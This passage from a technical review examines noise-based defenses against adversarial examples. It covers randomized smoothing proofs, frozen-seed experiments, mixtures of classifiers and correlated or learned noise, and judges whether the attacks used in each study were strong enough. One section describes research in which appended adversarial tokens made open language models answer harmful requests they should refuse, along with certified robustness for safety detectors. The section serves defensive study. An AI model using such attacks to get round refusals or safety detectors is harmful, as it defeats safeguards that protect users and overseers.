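*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) allowed up to 10,000 queries at the same perturbation budget and included noise inside the network. The table gives the success rates of three attacks on an ImageNet ResNet50. SignHunter estimates the sign of each gradient component, and NES estimates the gradient from random changes to the input.

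| Defense | Clean accuracy lost | Square Attack | SignHunter | NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Pixel noise, σ = 0.01 | 0.9 points | 85.9% | 64.5% | 97.0% |
| Pixel noise, σ = 0.02 | 2.1 points | 75.5% | 52.2% | 83.8% |
| Noise in a hidden layer | 0.2 points | 77.5% | 58.0% | 79.6% |
| Random scaling of the output | 0 points | 48.5% | 21.4% | 56.9% |

Noise in a hidden layer protected the network about as well as the stronger pixel noise and reduced clean accuracy much less. Dashtbani and colleagues had tuned the strength of the hidden-layer noise separately for each network, which may have improved its results.

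The last row shows their own defense, which multiplies the network's raw scores by a random factor between 0.5 and 1,000 before turning them into probabilities. This never changes which class has the highest score, so it cannot remove any adversarial examples. Yet it lowered the success of all three attacks more than noise did. A low success rate in this kind of test may therefore mean only that the attacker can no longer use the scores to find adversarial examples, just as a low success rate for PGD can mean that the gradients are misleading.

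Averaging recovers some of the lost information, at a price. Dashtbani and colleagues gave Square Attack 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and varied the number of queries per step:

| Noise | 1 query per step | 5 queries | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise, σ = 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Noise in a hidden layer | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% |

With pixel noise, successful attacks took an average of 48 queries without averaging and 1,829 when averaging ten queries per step. But averaging may not be the best way to use those queries. In the main CIFAR-10 test, which used a different set of images, Square Attack succeeded 89.8% of the time against the same pixel noise when it could use all 10,000 queries without averaging.

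Success rates also vary with the details of the attack. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, used the same type of CIFAR-10 network, the same pixel noise and at most 1,000 queries. In their tests, the Square Attack succeeded 80.5% of the time, compared with 56.8% in the table.

The kind of attack matters even more. Javeri and colleagues found that pixel noise lowered the success rate of Bandit, an attack that estimates gradients, from 82.7% to 11.6% when they limited the overall size of the perturbation. Noise gave no protection against BruSLe, which replaces a small number of pixels. Its success rate went from 79.8% to 82.9%. A likely reason is that Bandit divides the difference between two scores by the size of a small step, which magnifies the noise, while replacing whole pixels can change the scores by much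 more than the noise does.

Javeri and colleagues point out that averaging removes random variation, so noise with a fixed distribution only raises the number of queries an attacker needs. Averaging doesn't remove a fixed bias, so their own defense distorts the scores in the same misleading way every time, without changing the label. Gao and colleagues add that an attacker may be able to work out which random changes a defense uses and average over them on their own computer, without using up queries.

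Lucas and colleagues describe an attacker who resubmits one altered image until the random noise causes an error. This attacker needs only the label that the network returns each time, not the scores.

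## Randomized smoothing: noise with a proof, and the same noise frozen

Every robust accuracy measured for VOneNet and the other noisy networks is an upper bound. Randomized smoothing, another defense based on noise, has a lower bound that holds against every attack. It adds Gaussian noise of equal variance to every pixel, which is much simpler than the variability of a cortical neuron. The protection does not seem to depend on the noise being unpredictable. When Lucas and colleagues used the same noise for every image, smoothing resisted their attack about as well as it did when the noise varied.

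### A vote that small changes cannot overturn

A smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each copy, runs an ordinary network on all of them and takes a majority vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* proves that the result of the vote stays the same for every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

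Here p is the chance that the network gives the winning label on one noisy copy, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes the worst case, in which one other label has all the remaining probability. With σ = 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

The proof looks for the network that would be easiest to attack. The noisy copies of an image form a cloud, and a perturbation of length d moves the cloud's center by d. Many different networks could label 90% of the original cloud correctly. The one that does worst on the shifted cloud has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the shift. For that network, only the noise along the attacker's direction matters, and the chance of a correct label on one copy is

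Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

Every other network with the same p does at least as well. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this gives:

| Length of the perturbation | Lowest possible chance of a correct label on one copy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.64 | 50% |
| 1 | 24% |

The vote is safe as long as this chance stays above 50%. The table also gives a guarantee for a network that uses a single noise draw. The proof doesn't use gradients, so gradient obfuscation cannot inflate the result. No one could prove a radius larger than R from p alone, because the network with the flat boundary would fail beyond R.

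The vote itself can make a network more robust only if the network is nonlinear. Smoothing a linear network leaves all its decisions unchanged, and R is the distance to its boundary.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certification procedure estimates it. It uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a value that p exceeds with 99.9% confidence. If the network labels 90% of the 100,000 copies correctly, the certified radius is about 0.63, instead of the 0.64 it would be if p were known to be exactly 90%. Even if the network labels all of them correctly, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, while an ordinary prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

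Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the perturbation. The paper gives these results for a ResNet50 trained on noisy pictures, using the best noise level for each length:

| Length of the perturbation | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
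| 2 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

These figures allow a rough comparison with VOneResNet50. Piper and colleagues' attack reduced its accuracy to 4.2% with perturbations of length 2.4, so its true robust accuracy at that length is at most 4.2%. The smoothed network with σ = 1 has at least 12% accuracy at length 3, so it is more robust to large perturbations, although its clean accuracy is far lower. For small perturbations, the comparison is inconclusive. Changing every pixel of an ImageNet picture by 1/1020 produces a perturbation of length 0.38, at which the smoothed network with σ = 0.25 is guaranteed at least 49% accuracy. VOneResNet50 had 62.6% under attack, but that is an upper bound, and its true robust accuracy could be below 49%.

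The certificate is much weaker at the standard budget for CIFAR-10. Changing all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 is a perturbation of length 1.74. With σ = 0.5, the network would have to classify more than 99.97% of noisy copies correctly to certify an image against such a change. A radius of 0.64 covers a change of only about 3/255 to every pixel value.

### Why the proof does not cover Poisson-like noise

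VOneNet adds its noise after a layer of filters, and that layer may amplify the attacker's change before the noise can mask it. A certificate therefore needs a bound on the layer's sensitivity Δ, the largest factor by which it can increase the length of any change. For constant Gaussian noise after the layer, the smoothing theorem then guarantees a radius of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p) / Δ

If the layer can quadruple the length of a change, the radius in the example falls from 0.64 to 0.16.

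Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, had already certified the robustness of networks that add noise after the first layer. They borrowed the method from differential privacy, which adds noise to the results of database queries so that changing one record has little effect on the distribution of answers. They treat the image as the database and its pixels as the records, and make the noise proportional to Δ and to the size of the attack they want to resist. The guarantee holds through all later layers, whatever they compute, unless a connection bypasses the noise.

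Lecuyer and colleagues recommend adding the noise early, because bounds on sensitivity become looser when they combine several layers. They also hold Δ constant during training, because the network would otherwise learn to amplify its signal and void the guarantee. Their certified networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with noise after the first layer, had 60% certified accuracy for perturbations up to length 0.1, and clean accuracy about nine points lower than without the defense. Their bounds for attacks that limit the change to each pixel were too loose to be practical.

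The VOneBlock meets several of these conditions. Its filters are fixed, so training cannot increase their sensitivity. The simple and complex cells do not amplify the filters' outputs, and ResNet50's bypass connections all come after the noise. Someone could therefore calculate Δ once and certify the Gaussian version of VOneNet, although the certified radius might be very small.

Poisson-like noise creates a further problem because its strength depends on the image. The smoothing proof compares two noise distributions with the same shape and different centers, but here the attacker also changes the shape. Suppose the variance of the noise equals the activation. A silent unit then outputs exactly zero on every draw. If the attacker raises its activation to 0.01, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the unit almost never outputs exactly zero. A later layer could detect that difference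 every time, however small the change in activation. No certificate can rule this out without assumptions about the later layers.

The VOneBlock avoids this extreme case because even its silent units have noise with a standard deviation of 0.76. But the standard deviation still rises to 1.85 at an activation of 1, and later layers could detect such changes across 1.6 million units. Limiting Δ alone is not enough for a proof, which would also have to bound how much the whole noise distribution can change. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* extends guarantees beyond Gaussian noise to the exponential family, a broad class of distributions, but using a different distribution does not by itself account for noise that varies with the image.

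### Three defenses with frozen seeds

A computer generates random noise from a starting number called a seed, and resetting the seed reproduces the same noise. Lucas and colleagues used this to make three randomized defenses deterministic, then attacked both versions of each with PGD on CIFAR-10.

In the first test, smoothing used the same set of noise patterns for every prediction. The frozen and random versions differed with one or two noisy copies of the image, but had the same robust accuracy with about five or more. The original method uses 100. Lucas and colleagues concluded that the protection comes from averaging the predictions for several inputs near the image, and that the noise doesn't need to be unpredictable.

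Freezing the noise voids the certificate, because the proof concerns the average over all possible noise. An attacker who knows the five fixed patterns only has to fool the network on three of the five noisy copies. Knowing the patterns did not help PGD, but it might help a stronger attack.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a vote over enough frozen draws is almost as robust as the original random classifier. The number of draws must grow with the logarithm of the number of perturbations the attacker can choose from. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who changes 3,072 pixel values by up to 8 whole brightness steps has at most 17 options for each value. The natural logarithm of the number of possible perturbations is then about 8,700, so the theorem would require roughly thousands of draws. Five draws were enough against PGD, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that five would be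 enough against every attack.

The second defense adds noise to the image, then adjusts the pixels step by step to make the image look more typical of the training data. It uses an energy-based model, which scores how likely an image is. Freezing the noise made almost no difference, whether the defense processed one, two or five noisy copies.

Only the diffusion defense lost much accuracy, falling from 88% to 67% with one frozen noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised its accuracy to 83%, and using three restored it to the original level.

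The rapid recovery could mean the attack was weak. Someone who knows that the defense alternates between two patterns can compute both gradients and average them exactly. Either the network is much harder to fool on both patterns than on one, or PGD worked poorly against the alternation. The 88% accuracy is an upper bound from 2023, and Liu and Wei's later attack on a similar defense left far less.

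A deterministic version also lets an evaluator search for adversarial examples without gradients. Lucas and colleagues did this by testing a grid of points in small slices, of one to six dimensions, of the space around an image. They tried it on a network without noise whose layers keep only their largest activations, a defense already known to obfuscate gradients. Among the images for which at least one search method found an adversarial example, one run of PGD succeeded on 63% and the grid search on 95%. On an undefended network, these figures were 92% and 98%.

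### The cost of fresh noise

Fresh noise helps the persistent attacker described earlier, who submits the same altered image until the network makes an error. A network that labels the image correctly 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of labeling it correctly 20 times in a row (0.95²⁰).

This calculation applies to a single image, so a network with 95% robust accuracy on a test set won't necessarily fall to 36%. If it is always right on 95% of the images and always wrong on the rest, repeated attempts don't lower its accuracy. The drop depends on how many images get labels that vary between attempts. Lucas and colleagues argue that a random classifier can never be more robust than its frozen version against this attacker. That is true on average but not for every image, because a frozen draw may be wrong on an image that most draws get right.

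One experiment ran a network on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes. Randomized smoothing was less robust than the same method with its noise frozen in every case, even with 100 copies per vote. Voting makes repeated attempts less effective but does not stop them when the vote is close. If the network is right on 60% of single copies, a vote of 101 copies is right about 98% of the time, so 20 attempts all fail only about two-thirds of the time. With 1,001 copies, the chance of a wrong vote becomes negligible.

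A frozen seed prevents the attacker from gaining anything by repeating a query, but anyone who learns the seed can tailor an attack to it. Computing the seed from the image would not solve the problem either, because the attacker could change one pixel by one step to get a new draw of the noise.

### When a random classifier can beat a deterministic one

These experiments found little benefit from unpredictability, but some theoretical results favor it. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) treat attack and defense as a game and study mixtures, which are classifiers that pick one of several networks at random for each image. They point out that a noisy network is a mixture with infinitely many members, one for each noise draw.

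Pinot and colleagues prove that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture of classifiers does better. The proof combines the classifier with a second one that is the best response to attacks on the first, so that an attack on one tends to fail on the other. The result assumes that the attacker is penalized for altering images and so leaves them alone when an attack would fail. Standard robustness tests don't include this penalty. The researchers also give an example without it, in which the attacker moves every input toward the decision boundary and the defender cannot improve by changing the classifier.

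*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that when the attacker and the defender can both randomize, the game always has an approximate equilibrium, where neither can gain much by changing strategy. This makes random classifiers a natural choice in theory, but the proof does not show how to train a good one.

Pinot and colleagues' mixture of two networks had 55% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for adversarial training. Dbouk and Shanbhag later attacked this mixture, judging each change to the input by the errors it caused. Their attack brought the mixture's robust accuracy below that of adversarial training alone in all ten CIFAR-10 comparisons, which covered five types of network and two ways to limit the perturbation. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, the mixture had 35.9% robust accuracy under PGD but 19.5% under their attack,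 compared with 24.3% for the adversarially trained network alone. They also varied the probability of using each network, and always using the adversarially trained one gave the highest accuracy.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out exactly when a mixture helps. Let risk be the error rate under a perfect attack. Then

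risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − average gap

For each image, the gap is the share of members that the attacker can fool with separate perturbations, minus the largest share that a single perturbation can fool. A mixture beats its best member only if the gap more than makes up for including weaker members. The earlier example of two linear networks has a gap of one half, because the attacker can fool either network but not both with the same perturbation. The mixture therefore has 50% robust accuracy, although each network alone has 0%.

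The gap is zero if the same perturbation fools every vulnerable member, as happens when noise only moves a unit's threshold up or down. Noise can create a useful gap only if different draws require perturbations in different directions.

For two-class problems, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also prove that some deterministic classifier is at least as robust as any given random one. They choose a cutoff c and define a deterministic classifier that outputs class 1 whenever the random classifier's probability of outputting class 1 is above c. The average risk over all cutoffs is no higher than the random classifier's risk, so at least one cutoff must do as well. The theorem covers noise in hidden layers as well as in the pixels.

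The best cutoff may not be the 0.5 that a majority vote uses. In the earlier example, the noisy unit's input was 3 for half the images and 1 for the others. A second class now has inputs of −3 and −1, and the attacker can move each input by 1.2 toward the other class. Without noise, a threshold at zero classifies 50% of attacked images correctly, and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 raises this to 69%. A fixed threshold of 0.3 without noise reaches 75%, because it gets every attacked image in the second class right and half of those in the first. It also classifies all the clean images correctly, while the noisy unit gets only 92% of them right.

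With three or more classes, a random classifier can have higher robust accuracy than any deterministic one. For example, an attacker might be able to make any two of three images from different classes identical, but not all three. Each pair then has a meeting point, where a deterministic classifier has to choose one of two labels. An image is safe only if the classifier chooses its label at both of its meeting points. This can be true of at most one image, so robust accuracy is at most 1/3. A classifier that picks between the two labels by coin flip at each meeting point is right half the time on every image. With n images arranged this way, the best deterministic classifier scores 1/n, while the random classifier still scores 1/2.

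Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* that the random classifier's advantage can come close to 50 percentage points on several constructed datasets. They also show that randomness can help only if the conflicts between images form one of three patterns. Two images conflict if they belong to different classes and lie within twice the perturbation budget of each other. With a budget of 8/255, conflicting images can differ by at most 16 brightness steps in any pixel, which must be rare for photographs of different objects. The advantage in these examples is therefore unlikely to explain the robustness of noisy image classifiers.

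These theorems compare ideal classifiers under perfect attacks, and the deterministic alternative may be hard to build, so a real network with noise might still beat the same network without it. But when there are only two classes, a suitable deterministic classifier always exists, so any advantage from noise must come from the limits of the available networks.

### Bounds from attacks and bounds from proofs

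Attacks again gave little information about randomized defenses in a study of language models. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether added text could make three open models answer harmful requests that they should refuse. Under their strongest attack on 50 requests, models with deterministic defenses refused 0% of the requests in all but one case, where they refused 2%. Models with defenses that randomly masked or replaced parts of the input still refused between 62% and 88%.

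Chen and colleagues think the figures were higher because the randomness obstructed the attack's search and made it miss many successful inputs. They expected the true robustness to be low because the attacker could add 20 tokens (words or parts of words), enough to change the meaning of a request. The measured rates are valid upper bounds on robustness, but probably very loose ones.

They therefore adapted randomized smoothing to text to obtain lower bounds as well, and applied it to safety detectors, which judge whether a request is harmful. For a detector based on GPT-4o that randomly replaces tokens, the certificate covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the request. For one based on Llama-3-8B, it covered an average of 6.41 when the attacker could change only an added suffix. Both averages are far below the 20 tokens allowed in the attacks. Neither the attacks nor the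 proofs establish how robust the defenses are to changes between those sizes.

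## Correlated noise modeled on cortex

The noise in VOneNet and the hearing model is independent in every unit, but cortical neurons share some of their variability, so their responses tend to rise and fall together from trial to trial. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble et al., 2026) tested whether correlated noise protects an artificial network better than independent noise. With the same total amount of noise, accuracy under the paper's strongest attack was 33% with correlated noise and 4% with independent noise. However, the attack probably did not average its gradients over noise draws.

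### Noise along the class boundary

The idea comes from a theory about learning from few examples. An animal that has seen three cats has to recognize a fourth that looks different. If its responses to each cat vary in the ways that cats differ from one another, the brain in effect gets extra examples. Venkatesh, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Neural Variability in Supporting Few-shot Generalization in Cortex*, derive three predictions from a model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud of responses:

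- The noise should have the same correlations as the differences between members of a class.
- With two classes, the noise should be vanishingly small in the direction that crosses the boundary between them.
- The noise should shrink as the number of examples grows.

Noise of the same total variance causes fewer errors when most of it lies along the class boundary rather than across it. Suppose a response lies at a distance of 1 from the boundary, and the noise has a total variance of 2 in two dimensions. If the noise is equally strong in both directions, the response stays on the correct side 84% of the time. If the variance is 0.1 across the boundary and 1.9 along it, the response stays on the correct side 99.9% of the time.

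Recordings from the visual cortex of mice were consistent with all three predictions. The variability aligned with the variation within each class. It shrank in a task-specific direction when the mice were engaged in a task, and in all directions as the images became familiar. Hu, Shang and colleagues had already found, in *Does the Neuronal Noise in Cortex Help Generalization?* (2019), that cortical noise resembles the changes within a movie clip more than the differences between clips. In an earlier presentation of the theory, Venkatesh's group added suitably correlated noise to the middle layers of a convolutional network, and this helped the network generalize to rotated images.

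None of this work concerned adversarial examples, and a defense may need the opposite kind of noise. An attacker pushes a response across the boundary, and noise along the boundary can't mask that push. *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (2020) describes a defense that trains a network to align its classification weights with the main directions of its noise. A classifier's weights point across its boundary, so the noise does too, and according to Venkatesh and colleagues' theory, noise in that direction does the most harm.

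### How Preble and colleagues shaped the noise

Preble and colleagues derived the noise from the attacks themselves:

1. They trained an ordinary network and chose one of its layers to receive the noise.
2. They attacked images and recorded how far each attack shifted the layer's activations, d = h(x′) − h(x), where h(x) is the layer's response to the clean image and h(x′) its response to the altered one.
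3. They computed the covariance matrix C of these shifts, which describes how much each unit moves and which units move together.
4. They rescaled C to set the total variance of the noise.
5. They added Gaussian noise with covariance C to the layer and retrained all the later layers on clean images for 10 epochs.

The retraining is necessary because an ordinary network performs poorly with noise it was not trained on. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that noise with a standard deviation of only 0.02 reduced a network's accuracy to chance until they trained it with noise.

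For comparison, Preble and colleagues used two simpler kinds of noise. Diagonal noise gives each unit its own variance but no correlations with other units. Identity noise is independent and equally strong in every unit.

Noise derived from attacks does not match Venkatesh and colleagues' second prediction, at least at first. The attacks push activations across the original network's boundary, so the noise is likely to be strong in that direction. But retraining can move the boundary. Suppose a layer has two units whose activations average +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The first has a standard deviation of 0.8 and the second 0.4, so the second is more reliable. However, an attacker can shift the second by 1.5 and the first by only 0.2. With a total noise variance of 2 and the best linear classifier for each kind of noise, the results are:

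| Noise | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under attack with the noise off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 25.1% | 25.1% |
| Identity | 88.7% | 51.9% | 53.8% |
| Diagonal | 91.9% | 75.2% | 78.6% |
| Full covariance | 90.2% | 76.7% | 80.4% |

Without noise, the classifier gives the second unit four times as much weight as the first. Full-covariance noise falls mostly on the second unit, so the retrained classifier gives it less than a quarter of the first unit's weight. The attack in this example is the strongest possible, so misleading gradients don't affect the result. Shaped noise can therefore produce real robustness by training later layers to give more weight to units that an attacker can't easily change.

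### Results on Fashion-MNIST

The main experiments used a small convolutional network and Fashion-MNIST, a set of grayscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The table gives accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.16 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 41 of 255 levels:

| Attack | Full covariance | Diagonal | Identity | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
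| Auto-PGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Square Attack | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

Preble and colleagues give higher Auto-PGD accuracies in their text than those in the table, for almost the same budget. The table's figures are better to use because they are lower and compare all four networks under the same settings.

Noise derived from one attack also helped against others. In most cases it worked best in the first three of the network's five possible layers. Correlations were an advantage except in the very first layer, which diagonal and identity noise protected better than full-covariance noise against weak and moderate attacks. Preble and colleagues suggest that attacks on this layer may target individual units, which a larger variance alone could protect, but they did not test this.

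Preble and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Full-covariance noise after the first block again gave higher robust accuracy under PGD than the simpler kinds of noise at the best noise level. That level, measured by total variance, was four times as high for an attack budget of 8/255 as for 4/255. More noise also lowered clean accuracy. They take this loss as a sign that they have not found the ideal noise shape, which would have as little noise as possible across the class boundary.

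Adversarial training worked better than correlated noise. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, a network trained with 80% adversarial examples had 74% accuracy under PGD, versus 57% with full-covariance noise. The true gap may be wider, because noise can weaken PGD and the adversarially trained network had no noise. Gaussian noise in the pixels was generally better than correlated noise at small and medium budgets, but correlated noise was better at large ones.

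Tests without an attacker provide cleaner evidence that correlations matter. Preble and colleagues also derived noise from ordinary image changes such as rotation. On strongly rotated pictures, the network with full-covariance noise was 63% accurate, compared with 30% for identity noise and 28% for no noise. On pictures with part of the object hidden, the figures were 78%, 44% and 46%. Gradient obfuscation cannot explain these gains, because rotating a picture or covering part of it requires no gradient. These image changes also fit the theory better, because rotating an object does not change what it is.

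But noise derived from one kind of change gave little or no protection against most others, and even noise derived from elastic distortions didn't protect against them. The method also needs the same picture with and without the change, labeled to show which is which. Preble and colleagues acknowledge that a brain would have to shape its noise in some other way, perhaps through evolution and local learning rules.

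### Whether the attacks were strong enough

The attack results pass two of the usual checks for hidden gradients, though neither check provides strong evidence here. FGSM, which takes one step, was weaker than PGD, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was weaker than Auto-PGD.

Square Attack missed many adversarial examples on the noisy networks. With identity noise, the network's accuracy was 59% under Square Attack and 4% under Auto-PGD, so at least 55 of those 59 points came from images whose adversarial examples Square Attack missed. The same comparison gives at least 63 of 71 points for diagonal noise and at least 42 of 75 for full covariance. Square Attack's results therefore cannot confirm that Auto-PGD found most of the adversarial examples.

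The likely reason is that noise in the network's scores misled Square Attack, as it did in the tests with limited queries. Preble and colleagues used attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library, and report only their budget, not their other settings. According to the library's documentation, *art.attacks.evasion*, Square Attack runs for 100 iterations by default. Croce and Hein used 1,000 iterations on randomized defenses and accepted a change only if it helped on average over 20 forward passes, which takes about 200 times as much computation as the default. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that averaging over 5 or 10 queries weakens noise defenses even when the total number of queries stays the same, although noise in hidden layers still gave some protection.

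Auto-PGD was a much better attack, but the noise may have weakened it too. The library's version takes 100 steps from each of five random starting points by default, and it has no setting for averaging gradients over noise draws. Unless Preble and colleagues added the averaging themselves, each step followed the gradient from a single draw. That can still work with small steps, but the default initial step is 0.1, more than half the maximum permitted change of 0.16. If a pixel's gradient has the right sign on 58% of draws, plain PGD with steps of that size moves the pixel by only about 27% of the maximum on average. Auto-PGD shrinks its steps as it runs, but noise can disrupt that too.

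Averaging the gradient over too few noise draws might explain some of the difference between the kinds of noise. Identity noise spreads over all the layer's units, and later layers can average much of it away. Full-covariance noise is concentrated in a few directions where many units move together, so it is harder to average away. It may therefore mask the attacker's change better, but it may also make the gradient vary more from draw to draw. A single-draw attack cannot separate these two effects.

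### Two tests that would separate the explanations

An attack with EOT would measure how much of the 33% comes from unreliable gradients. EOT applies to Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance because the noise distribution does not depend on the image. The evaluator would attack all three noisy networks with small steps and increase the number of noise draws until accuracy stopped falling. If accuracy with full-covariance noise fell to about the level of identity noise, its advantage would have been an artifact of the original attack. If it stayed near 33% while the others stayed low, sampling error could not explain the advantage, although a different attack might still reduce it.

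Switching the noise off during both the attack and the scoring would show how much robustness the later layers had learned. Preble and colleagues left the layers before the noise unchanged, so an attack still passes through the same early layers as in the original network. They also retrained the later layers of one network without noise, and this network, which provides a fair baseline, had 0% accuracy under Auto-PGD. If the noise-trained network kept, say, 25% accuracy with its noise off, most of its gain would come from its weights, as in the example with two units.

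If accuracy fell to zero with the noise off, the result would be harder to interpret, because the noise could have protected the network either through masking or by making the gradients unreliable. Only the attack with EOT could distinguish between these explanations.

### Learned noise and adversarial training

Other researchers let the network learn how much noise to add. Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, added noise to each weight v of a network:

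ṽ = v + α · η

where η is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's weights, and α is a number that the network learns for each layer. Training on clean images alone pushed α below 0.01 in every layer, because noise only made the task harder. That network had 0% accuracy under PGD. Rakin and colleagues therefore combined the noise with adversarial training, which gave the network a reason to keep α high, mainly in its early layers.

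On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a small network, ResNet-20, had 45.9% robust accuracy with learned noise and 39.1% with adversarial training alone. Clean accuracy was also about one point higher with the noise. The attack was PGD with only seven steps and no averaging. When Rakin and colleagues switched the noise off, robust accuracy fell to 31.5%. In six of the seven network sizes they tested, the noise-trained network without its noise was less robust than the adversarially trained one. For most of these networks, training with noise therefore added no robustness that remained once the noise was off.

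Rakin and colleagues denied that the rest of the gain came from gradient obfuscation. Their networks showed none of the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues had listed, and accuracy stopped falling after about 40 attack steps. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, tested this argument on ImageNet. They trained a ResNet50 on 100 of the classes and fine-tuned DeiT-S, a vision transformer, on all 1,000. They attacked both with 10 steps of PGD and five restarts, then repeated the attack with EOT, using 25 draws per step for the ResNet50 and 5 for DeiT-S. These are the results at 4/255 for versions that learned one noise strength per layer:

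| Network, with adversarial training | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 without noise | 78.1% | 50.9% | – |
| ResNet50 with noise in the weights | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| ResNet50 with noise in the activations | 82.1% | 55.1% | 42.6% |
| DeiT-S without noise | 65.0% | 27.2% | – |
| DeiT-S with noise in the weights | 68.8% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

Under plain PGD, noise seemed to raise robust accuracy by up to ten points. Under EOT, the noisy networks did worse than the same networks without noise in all 16 versions that Popovic and colleagues tested, across two budgets. The apparent gain was false, because EOT found adversarial examples that plain PGD had missed. EOT also computed 5 or 25 times as many gradients, so a much longer plain attack might have found them too, without averaging.

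The noise may have weakened adversarial training as well as the evaluation. Adversarial training needs strong attacks, but these networks trained on attacks that their own noise had disrupted. Weaker training attacks usually produce higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, which is the pattern in the table.

Correlated learned noise has not had the same test. Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Colored Noise Injection for Training Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, let the network learn correlations as well as strengths. They wrote the covariance of the noise as

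Σ = Λ + VVᵀ

where Λ is a diagonal matrix that gives each weight its own independent noise, and V has five columns, each of which describes a pattern of weights that vary together. They also used adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, they compared three networks under seven steps of PGD without EOT:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 83.8% | 39.1% |
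| With independent learned noise | 82.8% | 46.1% |
| With correlated learned noise | 78.5% | 48.8% |

The correlations raised robust accuracy by 2.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.4 points. With more attack steps, robust accuracy fell to about 33% and leveled off, which Zheltonozhskii and colleagues took as confirmation of real robustness. But the drop of about 16 points also shows that seven steps were far too few, and 33% is below the 39.1% of adversarial training alone. That comparison is not quite fair, because the 39.1% also comes from a seven-step attack and would probably fall under a longer one.

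They also tried NAttack, a gradient-free attack that searches for a distribution of successful perturbations. Accuracy under NAttack was 48.9% with correlated noise and 33.2% with adversarial training alone. Longer PGD attacks reduced the noisy network's accuracy to about 33%, so NAttack must have missed many of that network's adversarial examples, as Square Attack did in Preble and colleagues' experiments.

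Without adversarial training, Preble and colleagues' correlated noise has a baseline of 0%, so it could still provide a real gain even after a large drop under EOT. Learned noise had a much higher baseline because it was compared with adversarial training, which was already robust, and it failed to improve on that under EOT. Any gain from correlated noise may not be worth the lost clean accuracy, since adversarial training already reaches 74% and correlated noise reaches at most 57%.
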